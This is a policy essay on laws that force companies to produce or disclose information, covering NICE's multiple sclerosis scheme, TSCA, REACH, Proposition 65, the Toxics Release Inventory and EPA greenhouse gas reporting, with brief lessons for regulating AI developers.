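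Palace, Duddy and colleagues (2018) reported ten-year results for 4,862 patients in *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis*. One statistical model estimated that the drugs had reduced the worsening of disability by 28%. The model originally specified for the scheme estimated 7%, although a version that let the rate of progression change over time gave 24%. The two main models agreed much more closely on quality of life, which mattered more for the price. They estimated that the drugs had reduced its decline by 23% to 24%. Patients took about four years longer to need a stick to walk 100 metres. The benefit seemed to fade with time.

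NICE used this evidence when it reappraised the drugs in 2018. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the committee preferred the scheme's results to those of the original trials because they covered ten years and ordinary NHS patients. In appraisals of newer drugs, NICE had assumed that the benefit halved after five years, but for the scheme's drugs it could use ten years of observations and apply that reduction only afterwards.

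By then, sixteen years had passed since the original refusal, and NICE had recommended six newer drugs for the disease. It had generally compared these with the first four drugs, assuming that the scheme was supplying those four cost-effectively, although this question was still open. Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* objected that NICE itself had found the older drugs not to be cost-effective, which made them a poor standard for judging new ones.

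### The power to stop paying

The clearest price cuts came after the scheme had ended. In an early draft of its 2018 guidance, NICE recommended only Extavia, a beta interferon that had not been part of the scheme. FDAnews' *NICE Approves Three MS Drugs After Price Reductions* (2018) reports that Avonex, Copaxone and Rebif then became cheaper and gained NICE's support, while Betaferon did not. NICE accepted Extavia and refused Betaferon because of their prices. The two are the same drug, and the committee assumed that they worked equally well.

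Refusing a drug is easier than withdrawing one. In 2018, NICE's *Appraisal consultation document* allowed people already on a treatment to continue until they and their doctors thought it right to stop. Claxton and colleagues found that NICE had no credible way to make a company carry out research it had promised in return for approval. It seemed unethical to take a useful treatment away from patients because its manufacturer had not finished a study, so companies would not have believed the threat. Claxton and colleagues suggested looking into contracts that would cut the price instead.

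Since 2016, NICE has been able to recommend that the Cancer Drugs Fund pay for a promising cancer drug for a limited period while data are collected, after which NICE appraises the drug again. The second appraisal gives NICE a set time to refuse the drug, which the multiple sclerosis scheme lacked for most of the time it ran, but NICE must still be willing to refuse. *NICE and Fair?* found that NICE became more lenient about evidence over its first two decades, and a company that expects a committee to accept weak evidence has less reason to pay for a trial.

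## Chemical safety laws that make companies produce data

NICE can get evidence from manufacturers because it can refuse to pay for their products. Regulators of industrial chemicals rarely have that leverage. When EPA began reviewing such chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 were already in commerce, and their makers had little to gain by studying them. The United States and the European Union have since taken nearly opposite approaches to getting safety data from chemical companies, differing mainly in how they treat a chemical that nobody has studied.

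### Why companies choose not to know

A company usually understands its own product better than anyone else does and can study it most cheaply, but it also has good reasons not to. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, builds on an argument that the legal scholar Mary Lyndon made in 1989. Safety research is expensive and often inconclusive. Customers can't easily check or compare claims about long-term safety, so the research seldom increases sales. A clean animal study shows only that a chemical did not cause a few kinds of harm under one kind of exposure, whereas a finding of cancer in animals damages the product even if nobody knows whether it applies to people. Once a result is public, competitors that sell the same chemical can use it without paying for it.

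Courts and regulators also discourage companies from studying their products. In American injury suits, the victim generally has to prove that the product caused the harm, and a company's own research may supply that proof. Regulators have to justify their rules with evidence, so they tend to start with the best-studied chemicals. A company that studies its product therefore makes regulation more likely, and its customers may then switch to a substitute that nobody has studied.

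Wagner's examples suggest that some of this ignorance would have taken little research to remedy. Johnson & Johnson received 150 more serious complaints about tampons between 1975 and 1980, but a court found that the company had never studied, up to the time of the trial, whether tampons were connected with vaginal infections. When government scientists investigated toxic shock syndrome, their second study identified the bacterium responsible within three to four weeks.

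Too little testing can also hurt a company. Merrell Dow did little safety research on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and lost early lawsuits over birth defects. Later studies indicated that the drug causes birth defects extremely rarely, if at all, so earlier studies might have protected the company. Wagner accepts that companies sometimes have reason to do safety research, but usually only when they face heavy liability or a legal requirement.

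Good's result that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker depends on the decision-maker being able to ignore the information. Information can still hurt a company, because the company can't make a court or a regulator ignore it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product earns its maker 30 and has a 10% chance of being hazardous. A reliable test costs 1, and if it finds a hazard, the regulator takes the product off the market. Leaving lawsuits aside, a company that doesn't test earns 30. One that tests pays 1 and has a 90% chance of keeping the 30, so it expects to earn 26. Testing costs the company 4 on average, and would cost it 3 even if the test were free. If a hazardous product causes 100 in harm to other people, the test prevents 10 in harm on average, so the public would want it done.

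### Penalty defaults

In 1989, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, writing about contracts, described a kind of rule that reverses this incentive. A default rule fills a gap that the parties left in a contract. Most defaults give the parties roughly what they would have chosen. A penalty default, which is one type of information-forcing rule, gives at least one of them something it would not want, so that it has to speak up to get different terms.

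In *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, Karkkainen (2006) recounts the 1854 English case of *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A miller sued a carrier for lost profits after a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court held that the carrier did not owe him for unusual losses that it had no reason to know about. Suppose a late delivery costs most customers £5 but costs this miller £200. If carriers had to cover every loss, the miller could stay silent, pay the ordinary price, and leave the carrier with a risk it didn't know about. Under the court's rule, he can recover only £5 if he stays silent. He therefore has a reason to reveal the £200, and the carrier can then take more care or charge him more.

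Karkkainen applies the idea to environmental law. A harsh rule applies unless the company offers an acceptable alternative, and to get that alternative approved, the company has to disclose what it knows. It may also have to find out something that nobody knew, which the miller did not. In the invented example, the regulator could simply ban sales of untested products:

| | Untested products may be sold | Untested products may not be sold |
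|---|---|---|
| Company doesn't test | 30 | 0 |
| Company tests | 26 | 26 |
| Company's gain from testing | −4 | 26 |

The product, the test and the risk are the same in both columns, but under the second rule the company loses money if it doesn't know whether the product is safe. The drawback of this rule is that it also removes some safe products. If the product would earn only 1, the company will give it up rather than pay for the test, even though it is 90% likely to be safe. Some people regard this as an advantage. Wagner cites the argument that testing demands on pesticides and other chemicals are good because owners of marginally useful products will withdraw them instead of paying for research. Any reduction in risk from such a withdrawal is a direct effect, since nobody has learned anything about the product.

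Karkkainen's leading example is California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. A business must warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. For cancer, the limit is one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 a day, and private citizens can sue. Because the business has to prove that the risk is insignificant, it may lose in court when the science is uncertain.

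A business can avoid this risk by keeping exposure below a numerical limit, but only if a state agency has set one. Companies therefore had a reason to give the agency data and help it set limits, and California set nearly 300. Manufacturers also removed lead from taps, ceramics, crystal glassware and the foil caps on wine bottles.

Between 1988 and 1997, air emissions of carcinogens fell by 85% in California and 50% nationally, according to David Roe, who helped write the law and credits it with the difference. Other pollution rules and changes in industry practice may explain part of the gap. Karkkainen doubts that the warnings did much to reduce pollution, since many were only newspaper notices or signs on a factory fence. He attributes more of the effect to polluters' fear that a jury would find their warnings inadequate.

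### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company could keep selling an existing chemical without testing it. EPA could order tests, but first had to find that the available data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities and exposure was, or might be, substantial. EPA therefore needed some evidence about a chemical before it could require companies to produce more.

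EPA then had to write a regulation, which could take two to ten years, according to Stephenson's *Chemical Regulation* (2006), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 1994, officials had estimated that issuing one such rule cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals and had not finished assessing those. By 2006, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%.

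Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before they started making a new chemical and hand over any test data they had. The law did not require them to have any, and most notices contained little or no toxicity data. EPA instead estimated a new chemical's dangers using data on chemicals with similar molecular structures, and these estimates were sometimes inaccurate. Even so, its reviews led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals. EPA's ability to intervene before a product had customers seems to have mattered more than the quality of the data.

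Section 8(e) of the law requires a manufacturer to report immediately any information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its chemical presents a substantial risk. Wagner argues that this duty makes ignorance more attractive. The company in the invented example could otherwise pay 1 for a test and keep quiet about a bad result. Since it must report a bad result and can lose the product, its safest course is not to test. Stephenson notes that companies generally had no standing duty to submit results showing that a chemical was not toxic, so EPA could not count on seeing those either.

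Section 8(e) may still be worth having. Companies learn of some hazards without looking for them, for example when workers fall ill, and the section requires them to report those hazards to EPA. But it doesn't make companies run studies they have decided not to run.

EPA had more success in 1998, when it invited companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. Companies agreed to provide data for most of these chemicals, but more than 200 had no sponsor. Sponsors could use existing studies or computer predictions instead of new tests. By GAO's 2005 review, EPA had not settled on a method for deciding which of the chemicals to examine further.

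Better data would not necessarily have led to restrictions. By 2006, EPA had used the law to ban or limit only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 1989, it tried to phase out most uses of asbestos, a known human carcinogen. According to GAO, a federal appeals court threw out the rule in 1991 because it lacked "substantial evidence". The court read the law as requiring EPA to show that the risks outweighed the benefits and that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate remedy. Wagner cites a finding that EPA began no new action under that part of the law in the next six years. If the evidence against asbestos was not enough, a new toxicity study on an obscure solvent had little value as information because it had little chance of changing a decision.

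Secrecy also limited who could use the data. About 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential, and EPA lacked the staff to challenge many of the claims. State agencies could not get the information they wanted, which some planned to use to prepare for chemical emergencies.

Since Congress amended the law in 2016, EPA has been able to require tests by issuing an order, without first writing a regulation. Some of these orders still require EPA to make findings about risk or exposure, but according to EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, it can also demand data that it needs to review a new chemical or carry out a risk evaluation. The amendments also require EPA to make a risk determination on every new chemical submission. Previously, it made one for about 20% of submissions and let the rest go to market without one, so the change increased its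 workload about fivefold.

The first test orders concerned Pigment Violet 29. JD Supra's *EPA Issues TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* reports that EPA revised its draft risk evaluation after receiving the results and additional data from the only US manufacturer. Data that a company had to produce therefore informed an official decision. EPA issued orders for nine more chemicals in January 2021, and EPA (2022) announced further tests on eight of them in March 2022. By then, nearly six years after the reform, EPA had used its new power on only ten chemicals. EPA describes preparing an order as complex and resource-intensive, so the reform has reduced the agency's burden but not removed it.

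### REACH

The European Union's REACH regulation took effect in 2007. Applegate's *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH* describes it as drawing heavily on three decades of American experience. Its basic rule is "no data, no market". Companies must register each chemical they place on the European market in amounts above one metric ton a year. Environmental Defense Fund's *Across the Pond* points out that this applies to American exporters too. The required data increase with tonnage. Companies that register the same substance must share animal studies and divide the cost, which largely prevents competitors from using research they didn't pay for.

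| | TSCA before 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chemical with no safety data | Stays on sale | May not be sold above one metric ton a year |
| Who has to act first | EPA | The company |
| Who bears the cost of not knowing | The public and EPA | The company |
| Scale of the result | Tests required for fewer than 200 chemicals in about 30 years | More than 21,000 substances registered in about 10 years |

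The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the system, reports that companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations by May 2018, the last deadline for existing chemicals. The difference between the two figures in the table's last row is very large, even though they don't measure quite the same thing. A company can register a substance using old studies or by arguing that it resembles a chemical that has already been tested.

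In 2018, however, the agency found that about three quarters of the files it examined in detail lacked important safety information. It had chosen many of them because it already had concerns, so the share among all files was probably lower. But the agency had examined only a small share of registrations closely, and a company could start selling a chemical with a file that looked complete.

The invented example shows why this happens. A company that satisfies the rule with a poor file costing 0.2 earns 29.8, compared with 26 if it does the test properly. If the authority banned the product whenever it caught a poor file, it would have to catch more than about one in eight before proper testing became the better choice. A weaker penalty would require a higher detection rate. REACH's penalty for a poor file is much weaker than its penalty for having no file, because in practice the European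 agency usually asks for the missing data while the company continues to sell the chemical.

The law also shifts the burden of justifying the use of dangerous chemicals to companies. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a 2007 comparison of the two laws, explains that companies need authorization to use certain chemicals of very high concern and generally have to show that they can adequately control the risks or otherwise ensure safe use. By mid-2022, the EU had identified more than 220 substances of very high concern and required authorization for about 60 of them. The need for authorization gives companies a reason to look for substitutes even before a ban.

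It is hard to say how many of those restrictions resulted from the new data. Officials already knew that many of the listed substances were dangerous, and the EU had largely banned asbestos before REACH existed. European regulators also had more freedom to act on what they knew. REACH is therefore strong evidence that a penalty default can produce files, but weaker evidence that the files changed decisions.

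### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers, like chemical companies, know more about their products than any regulator does. The problem with section 8(e) also applies to them, since a developer that must report dangers but doesn't have to look for them may test less. A reporting duty works better alongside a duty to run evaluations, because a developer then can't legally avoid reporting by not testing.

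AI developers may have less incentive than chemical companies to stay ignorant of some dangers. A chemical company rarely sells more of a solvent because it has tested whether the solvent causes cancer. But an AI model's ability to find flaws in software is both a danger and a selling point, so its developer has a commercial reason to measure it. Few honest customers want help making a pathogen, so developers have much less commercial reason to test for that ability.

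A more serious difference is that there are no agreed methods for testing AI models for dangerous tendencies. Chemical regulators can require a standard rodent study and have a fair idea of what the result means. Even for chemicals, such methods took a long time to develop. In 1980, EPA first proposed a rule on the effects of certain solvents on the nervous system, and it finished a testing rule in 1993. Most of the critical comments it received came from the chemical industry. The rule covered ten chemicals and only some of the effects that worried the agency. A law that banned the release of AI models without adequate evaluations would have to define "adequate", and a loose definition would let developers choose easy tests, much as companies submitted poor files under REACH.

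Under California's Proposition 65, companies helped the state set numerical exposure limits because those limits protected them from lawsuits. AI developers might likewise help build good evaluations if passing them brought some legal protection. They would also have an interest in making the evaluations easy to pass, so the regulator would need enough expertise of its own to prevent that.

The other large difference is that a developer may modify an AI model within weeks and replace it within a year. A molecule stays the same, so a good study of it can inform decisions for decades and serve every company that sells it. If a regulator took two to ten years to require a test of an AI model, as EPA did for chemicals under the old TSCA, the model would probably be obsolete before the test began. Developers could use results from one model to predict the risks of the next, as EPA does with similar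 molecules, but the prediction would be least reliable when the new model had gained new abilities. A standing duty on the developer that covers each new model therefore makes more sense than ordering tests model by model.

AI regulators have an easier job reviewing what companies submit. The European Chemicals Agency can't closely examine 90,000 registrations, and companies know it. But only a small number of companies train the most capable AI models, so a competent office could read every file they submit.

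## The Toxics Release Inventory, where publication itself changed behaviour

The American and European chemical laws were meant mainly to get data to a regulator. The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, makes companies' pollution figures public but doesn't require anyone to pollute less. Reported releases still fell by almost half in eleven years, so the inventory is the strongest candidate for a disclosure duty that changes behaviour directly.

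Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in a law passed after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Most of the law concerned emergency planning, and *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes the inventory as a little-noticed, last-minute addition. EPA and most environmental groups took little interest in it because publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

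Under the original rules, a manufacturing plant had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and, within a year, made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of listed chemicals or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. It filed a standard form for each chemical, giving the pounds released into air, water and land. The form goes to EPA and the plant's state government, and EPA publishes the figures in a database. Most releases are legal, and a plant may estimate them instead of measuring them. In 2002, EPA put the cost of each report at about $1,100, according to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a sceptical article in the California Law Review.

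From 1988 to 1999, reported releases fell by 46%, and releases into the air by 61%. Graham and Miller's figures cover the same chemicals and industries throughout, so changes to the list don't explain the fall. Releases fell by 37% in the first five years but only 10% in the next five.

Later totals are harder to interpret because EPA added new industries in 1998, including metal mines. In 1999, 108 mines reported 4 billion pounds of releases, more than the roughly 20,700 original manufacturing plants combined. Total reported releases fell by 21% between 2013 and 2022, but EPA's *Trends in Releases* attributes most of that decline to metal mines disposing of less waste on land. Reported releases then rose 2% in 2023, to 3.35 billion pounds, according to Borst (2025), *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*.

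### Why a company might respond

Some managers learned from their own reports how much their companies polluted. Companies already collected pollution data for various permits, but each permit used a different measure, and nobody had added up the numbers. The inventory required executives to do so and to sign the result. After seeing its totals, Monsanto promised large cuts. Managers could have learned their own totals from a confidential report, but they needed published data to see how their plants ranked against competitors'. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, reports that many corporate environmental managers watched these rankings closely.

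Journalists and neighbours could put pressure on a company from outside. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants and found that having more newspapers nearby increased press coverage of a plant's emissions. Cohen cites a study in which releases fell further in states where more people belonged to environmental organizations. It is less clear how much ordinary residents learned. One study of house prices in Massachusetts found no significant response to the figures, but Nicholas Sanders found that new inventory data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

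Companies may also have cut releases because they expected the figures to lead to new rules. This falls somewhere between the two justifications, since companies reduce risk before officials have decided anything, but only because officials might act. If companies knew the government would never act on the data, this part of the direct effect would disappear.

### The evidence from share prices

Researchers have studied investors most, because their reactions are the easiest to measure. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined the first release of the data, in June 1989. Such a study first predicts each company's share return for the day from the movement of the whole market, then subtracts the prediction from what actually happened:

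abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The constants α and β are estimated from the company's returns over an earlier period. Hamilton found that companies in the inventory had statistically significant negative abnormal returns on the day the data were first released, losing an average of $4.1 million in stock value. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures.

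In *Information As Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the inventory was published later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. This is the best-known evidence for a direct effect through investors.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a flaw in the share-price studies. They treated each company's return as a separate piece of evidence, but EPA published every company's figures on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved many share prices at once. If N companies' abnormal returns each have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

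variance = (σ² / N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The earlier studies in effect set ρ to zero. Bui repeated the analysis for about 50 oil companies and found an average abnormal return of −0.7% at the first release, with a standard error of 0.3%. That fall is statistically significant if ρ is zero, but if ρ were only 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.7% and a fall of that size could easily be chance. Oil shares do move together. In 1990, the inventory came out on the same day that OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, announced a price increase, and the companies had positive abnormal returns.

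After correcting for the companies' shared publication date, Bui found no convincing evidence that publication affected oil companies' share prices. This weakens Hamilton's result but doesn't refute it, because shares in other industries may have reacted more.

Konar and Cohen's finding has another possible explanation. Cohen notes that when share prices fall after bad environmental news, the fall may simply equal the fines and clean-up costs that investors expect. Investors in 1989 may have marked down the shares of companies most likely to face new rules, and those companies may have cut emissions to prepare for those rules rather than because their share prices fell.

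A recent study also suggests that a lower share price may not be enough to make a company pollute less. *The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2026) examines an unexpected change in federal guidelines that made it easier for shareholders to bring climate proposals to a vote. Companies with high carbon emissions had abnormal returns of −1.6%, but there was no evidence that they reduced their emissions or toxic releases. The change gave shareholders more power but gave the public no new data, so the study tests only whether investor pressure reduces pollution.

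### Whether the reported fall was real

A plant can leave the inventory without polluting much less. Suppose it uses 10,500 pounds of a listed solvent a year as a cleaner and releases most of it. If it cuts its use by 6%, to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report the solvent, and its recorded releases fall to zero. It could also switch to an unlisted chemical, which might be more harmful. Small plants often drew little attention even when they reported. Among plants reporting less than 100,000 pounds, releases and transfers rose by 4% between 1995 and 1997, while larger plants reported a 7% fall. GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* describes how EPA reduced the detail further in 2006 by letting more plants file a short certificate instead of the full form.

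Accounting changes were probably more important. A plant might report an activity as recycling one year and count it the next year as part of the production process, which it doesn't have to report. One study that Graham and Miller cite found that such "paper changes" accounted for half the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994. If the same share applied to releases, the true fall by 1999 would be about 23%. But new methods sometimes raised the figures, as when the paper industry revised its estimates and some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

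*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes that companies mostly moved their waste elsewhere. It cites a 1998 study which found that chemical companies released less waste on site and transferred more off site, with no fall in total waste. But the 46% figure already counts waste that plants sent elsewhere for disposal, and a transfer for treatment or recycling can reduce harm. Manufacturers' total waste rose by 5% between 1991 and 1999, but their output rose by 48%, so waste per unit of output fell by nearly 30%.

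The most direct check on reported emissions is to measure the air. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops at the monitors. This doesn't prove misreporting, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses. If plants were the source of 30% of a chemical in the local air, a real 60% cut in their emissions would lower the concentration by only 18%.

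They also used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In data that follow Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. When the first digits of a chemical's monitored concentrations became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the emissions that plants reported to show a similar pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates. The test can't distinguish deliberate falsehood from careless guessing. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) also used Benford's law and found that lead reports became significantly more accurate after EPA tightened its rules on lead in 2001.

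More recent measurements found much larger errors. Since 2018, EPA has required oil refineries to measure benzene, which causes leukemia, at their fences. Oil & Gas Watch's *Refineries under reported benzene emissions by as much as 28 fold* describes an analysis of three refineries in 2019. Two modelling experts calculated the benzene concentrations the monitors would have measured if the refineries' reported emissions were right. The actual concentrations were 7, 27 and 28 times higher. At one refinery, a single leaking tank released more than eight tons in about two months, over three times what the refinery reported for the whole year. These three refineries may not be typical. The group behind the analysis had also sued EPA to get the monitors installed.

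Errors this large don't necessarily make the trend wrong. A refinery that reports a tenth of its true emissions every year will still show the correct percentage fall. The trend is wrong only if that fraction changes, for example because a company under pressure chooses increasingly favourable estimation methods.

### Other laws, including some that used the data

Nobody tracked releases before 1987, so they can't be compared before and after the inventory began. Researchers can instead compare plants that faced different rules, as Bui did for refineries. The refineries' output rose while their reported releases fell, and they didn't seem to be replacing listed chemicals with unlisted ones. But refineries that were in areas with stricter limits on ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide, or that spent more on controlling those pollutants, also released fewer toxic chemicals. Part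 of the fall was therefore a side benefit of conventional regulation.

Differences in state laws allowed a sharper test. Some states added further reporting, education or technical help to the federal program, and refineries there were no cleaner than those in states that added nothing. Other states set targets for cutting toxic releases by 10% to 70%, and refineries there were much cleaner after the targets took effect. Those refineries had started out dirtier than average, which may exaggerate the estimate even though Bui allowed for it. Bui concluded that publication most probably reduced releases because state and local governments used the data to regulate.

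Congress used the data too. In 1985, Representative Henry Waxman estimated that companies released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry called the figure paranoid. The first reports under the inventory showed 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times his estimate. According to Graham and Miller, this added momentum to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which imposed new controls on toxic air emissions. Those controls contributed to the fall in air releases during the 1990s.

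The 46% figure therefore mixes the two justifications, because part of it is a direct effect of publication and part came from laws that the data helped to bring about. The benefits of the controls on toxic air emissions belong to the value of information only if Congress would not have passed those controls without the figures. Otherwise, they belong to neither justification. The historical record is not enough to tell which is true, but a change in an official estimate by a factor of 34 is much more likely to alter a decision than the annual updates that followed.

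The direct effect was probably real but much smaller than the headline figure. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* goes further and argues that the inventory doesn't cause companies to pollute less. That is hard to reconcile with the early promises of large cuts, though these were only individual cases. The evidence against extra state reporting is less relevant to the federal program than it seems, because even refineries in states with no extra requirements were already publishing their figures.

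### When publication is likely to work

For publication to change behaviour, the figures have to be comparable. The inventory's standard forms let people rank companies, and executives whose companies appeared on lists of the top polluters wanted to be off them by the next year. In 1998, the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that let people rank polluters in their own county. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical industry's trade association warned members that they would have to make further cuts. EPA had already published the underlying data, so the new pressure came from making them easier to compare.

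But companies improve whatever the ranking counts, and the inventory counts pounds without adjusting for toxicity. Cutting a million pounds of a mild solvent therefore does far more for a company's rank than eliminating a thousand pounds of a potent carcinogen. Even so, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16% between 1995 and 1999, compared with 7% for all listed chemicals. An AI developer's published safety framework has no obvious equivalent of pounds, which makes this kind of ranking much harder.

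Publication also needs an audience that can understand the figures and act on them. A 2010 study cited in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* found that the inventory reduced health risks most in states that analysed the data and shared the results with the public. EPA left much of that work to others, and Environmental Defense has since closed Scorecard.

Finally, the company must be able to reduce the harm at moderate cost. EPA officials said reductions slowed after 1993 partly because plants had already made the cheap changes, such as better cleaning and maintenance, and had only new processes or products left to try. Even modest costs could outweigh the pressure of publicity. When a major metal recycler raised its prices between 1995 and 1997, plants began sending their waste to landfills instead. Publicly reported metal disposal on land rose by 185 million pounds from 1995 to 1998.

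## The US greenhouse gas reporting rule and the problem of pricing information

EPA could estimate what each Toxics Release Inventory report cost a company, but it had no comparable figure for what the published data were worth. US agencies have this problem whenever they write a rule that mainly produces information. They have to analyse the costs and benefits of major rules, and the cost of filling in a form is much easier to estimate than the value of a decision someone may make years later using the data.

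### The instructions to agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, reviews these analyses and explains how to write them in its Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB advised agencies that lacked data to consider postponing a decision while they studied the question, and to weigh the benefit of waiting against the cost of the research and any harm during the delay. OMB added that formal tools for valuing additional information were well developed and could help.

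OMB also pointed agencies to real options analysis, which businesses use to value the option to delay an investment. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) explained in a comment to OMB that this approach compares acting now with deferring the decision, rather than with never acting. Environmental economists use a related concept, quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

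This advice helps an agency decide whether to wait. It is less useful for a reporting duty, because the agency is making companies produce the information, and someone else may make the decision that the information improves. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) also criticizes OMB's guidance since 2003 as vague about harms whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence. Reporting duties are often a response to such harms.

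The Biden administration's 2023 revision of OMB's *Circular A-4* took a broadly similar approach to delay and covered repeals as well as new rules. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which now applies.

A reporting duty also has to satisfy the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency needs OMB's approval, which lasts at most three years, before it can put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. OMB has to decide whether the answers will have "practical utility", which the Act defines as the agency's ability to use the information, particularly to process it in a timely and useful way. OMB's regulations require the usefulness to be actual, not just theoretical.

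That test is close to the condition that information has value only if somebody can act on it. But the test is only pass or fail, so OMB can approve a form without anyone estimating how much it will improve a decision. An agency can also pass by publishing the data for others to use, even if no decision changes.

### Who reports, and who used the reports

In its budget for 2008, Congress told EPA to require reports of greenhouse gas emissions from every sector of the economy. EPA issued the rule in October 2009. It applies mainly to facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, a unit that weights each gas by how much it warms the climate. Suppliers of fossil fuels and industrial gases also report, as do sites that inject carbon dioxide underground. The rule's text also covers manure, but Congress has barred EPA from spending money on those reports.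 According to Bloomberg's *Trump EPA to Stop Tracking Emissions From Biggest Polluters* (2025), polluters reported about 2.6 billion metric tons for 2023.

EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), which proposes ending most of the program, estimates its cost to companies at $303 million a year, an average of roughly $37,000 for each of the about 8,200 facilities and suppliers that report. But the oil and gas industry bears $256 million of the total, and the other 46 source categories together account for only $47 million.

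EPA's impact analysis for the 2009 rule estimated the costs in dollars but described the benefits only qualitatively. EPA expected the data to improve policy, show the public what individual facilities emitted and help markets work better. It considered these benefits very difficult to quantify, so it reviewed earlier studies of reporting programs instead. They were hard to quantify because EPA wanted data broad enough to analyse a range of possible climate policies, and nobody knew which of them the government would adopt. Congress was then considering legislation for a national carbon market, which it never passed.

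EPA did use the data in some later rules. It analysed them when writing its 2016 standards for oil and gas facilities and municipal landfills, and its 2024 standards for power plants. It has also used them in phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, under a separate law. Several states use the data or EPA's reporting methods for their own emissions inventories. The Treasury's rules on a tax credit for storing carbon dioxide refer to the monitoring plans and annual figures that EPA publishes.

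These uses are hard to value without knowing what EPA, the states and the Treasury would have done if they hadn't had the reports. A 2022 law that imposed a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities depends on the reports most clearly, because the government can't bill a company without a figure for its emissions. In that case, though, the reports are used more to calculate what a company owes, like a tax return, than to decide which policy to choose.

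### The proposal to stop collecting

In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 categories and suspend it for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. EPA (2025) said this would save up to $2.4 billion, about what the program costs over eight years, and asserted that the program had "no material impact on improving human health and the environment".

EPA's main argument was legal. The Clean Air Act lets it demand information to develop certain standards, find violations or carry out other parts of the Act. EPA now reads this as requiring a closer link between continuous reporting and one of those purposes. On this reading, benefits to the Treasury, the states and the public, however large, can't justify the reporting requirement.

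EPA also argued that even if the law allowed the program, the data were no longer necessary. It had not written greenhouse gas standards for most of the industries that report, and it had no plans to. If it needed data for a rule, it could send a targeted request to the companies concerned. It also mentioned a federal survey of manufacturers' energy use, which takes place only every four years and gives less detail.

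Part of this is sound value-of-information reasoning. The value of an annual report is the improvement it makes over the next best source, and a targeted request might inform a single rule nearly as well. EPA also proposed to drop five categories it had added in 2024. Together they contained fewer than 50 facilities, and EPA expected their reports to add little to its understanding of national emissions, which makes the reports unlikely to change a decision.

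The argument is weaker for the program as a whole. A targeted request takes time, and one sent in 2030 can't recover measurements that nobody took in 2027. EPA also counted the full cost of reporting but treated several uses of the data as legally irrelevant. That may be a correct reading of the Act, but it leaves open whether the data are worth $303 million a year to the country.

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025) replied that ending collection would undercut EPA's expertise and decision-making and hamper the work of states and private companies. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2025), North Dakota and 22 other states supported the proposal. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation also supported it and argued that nobody had relied on the program in a way that should prevent EPA from ending it.

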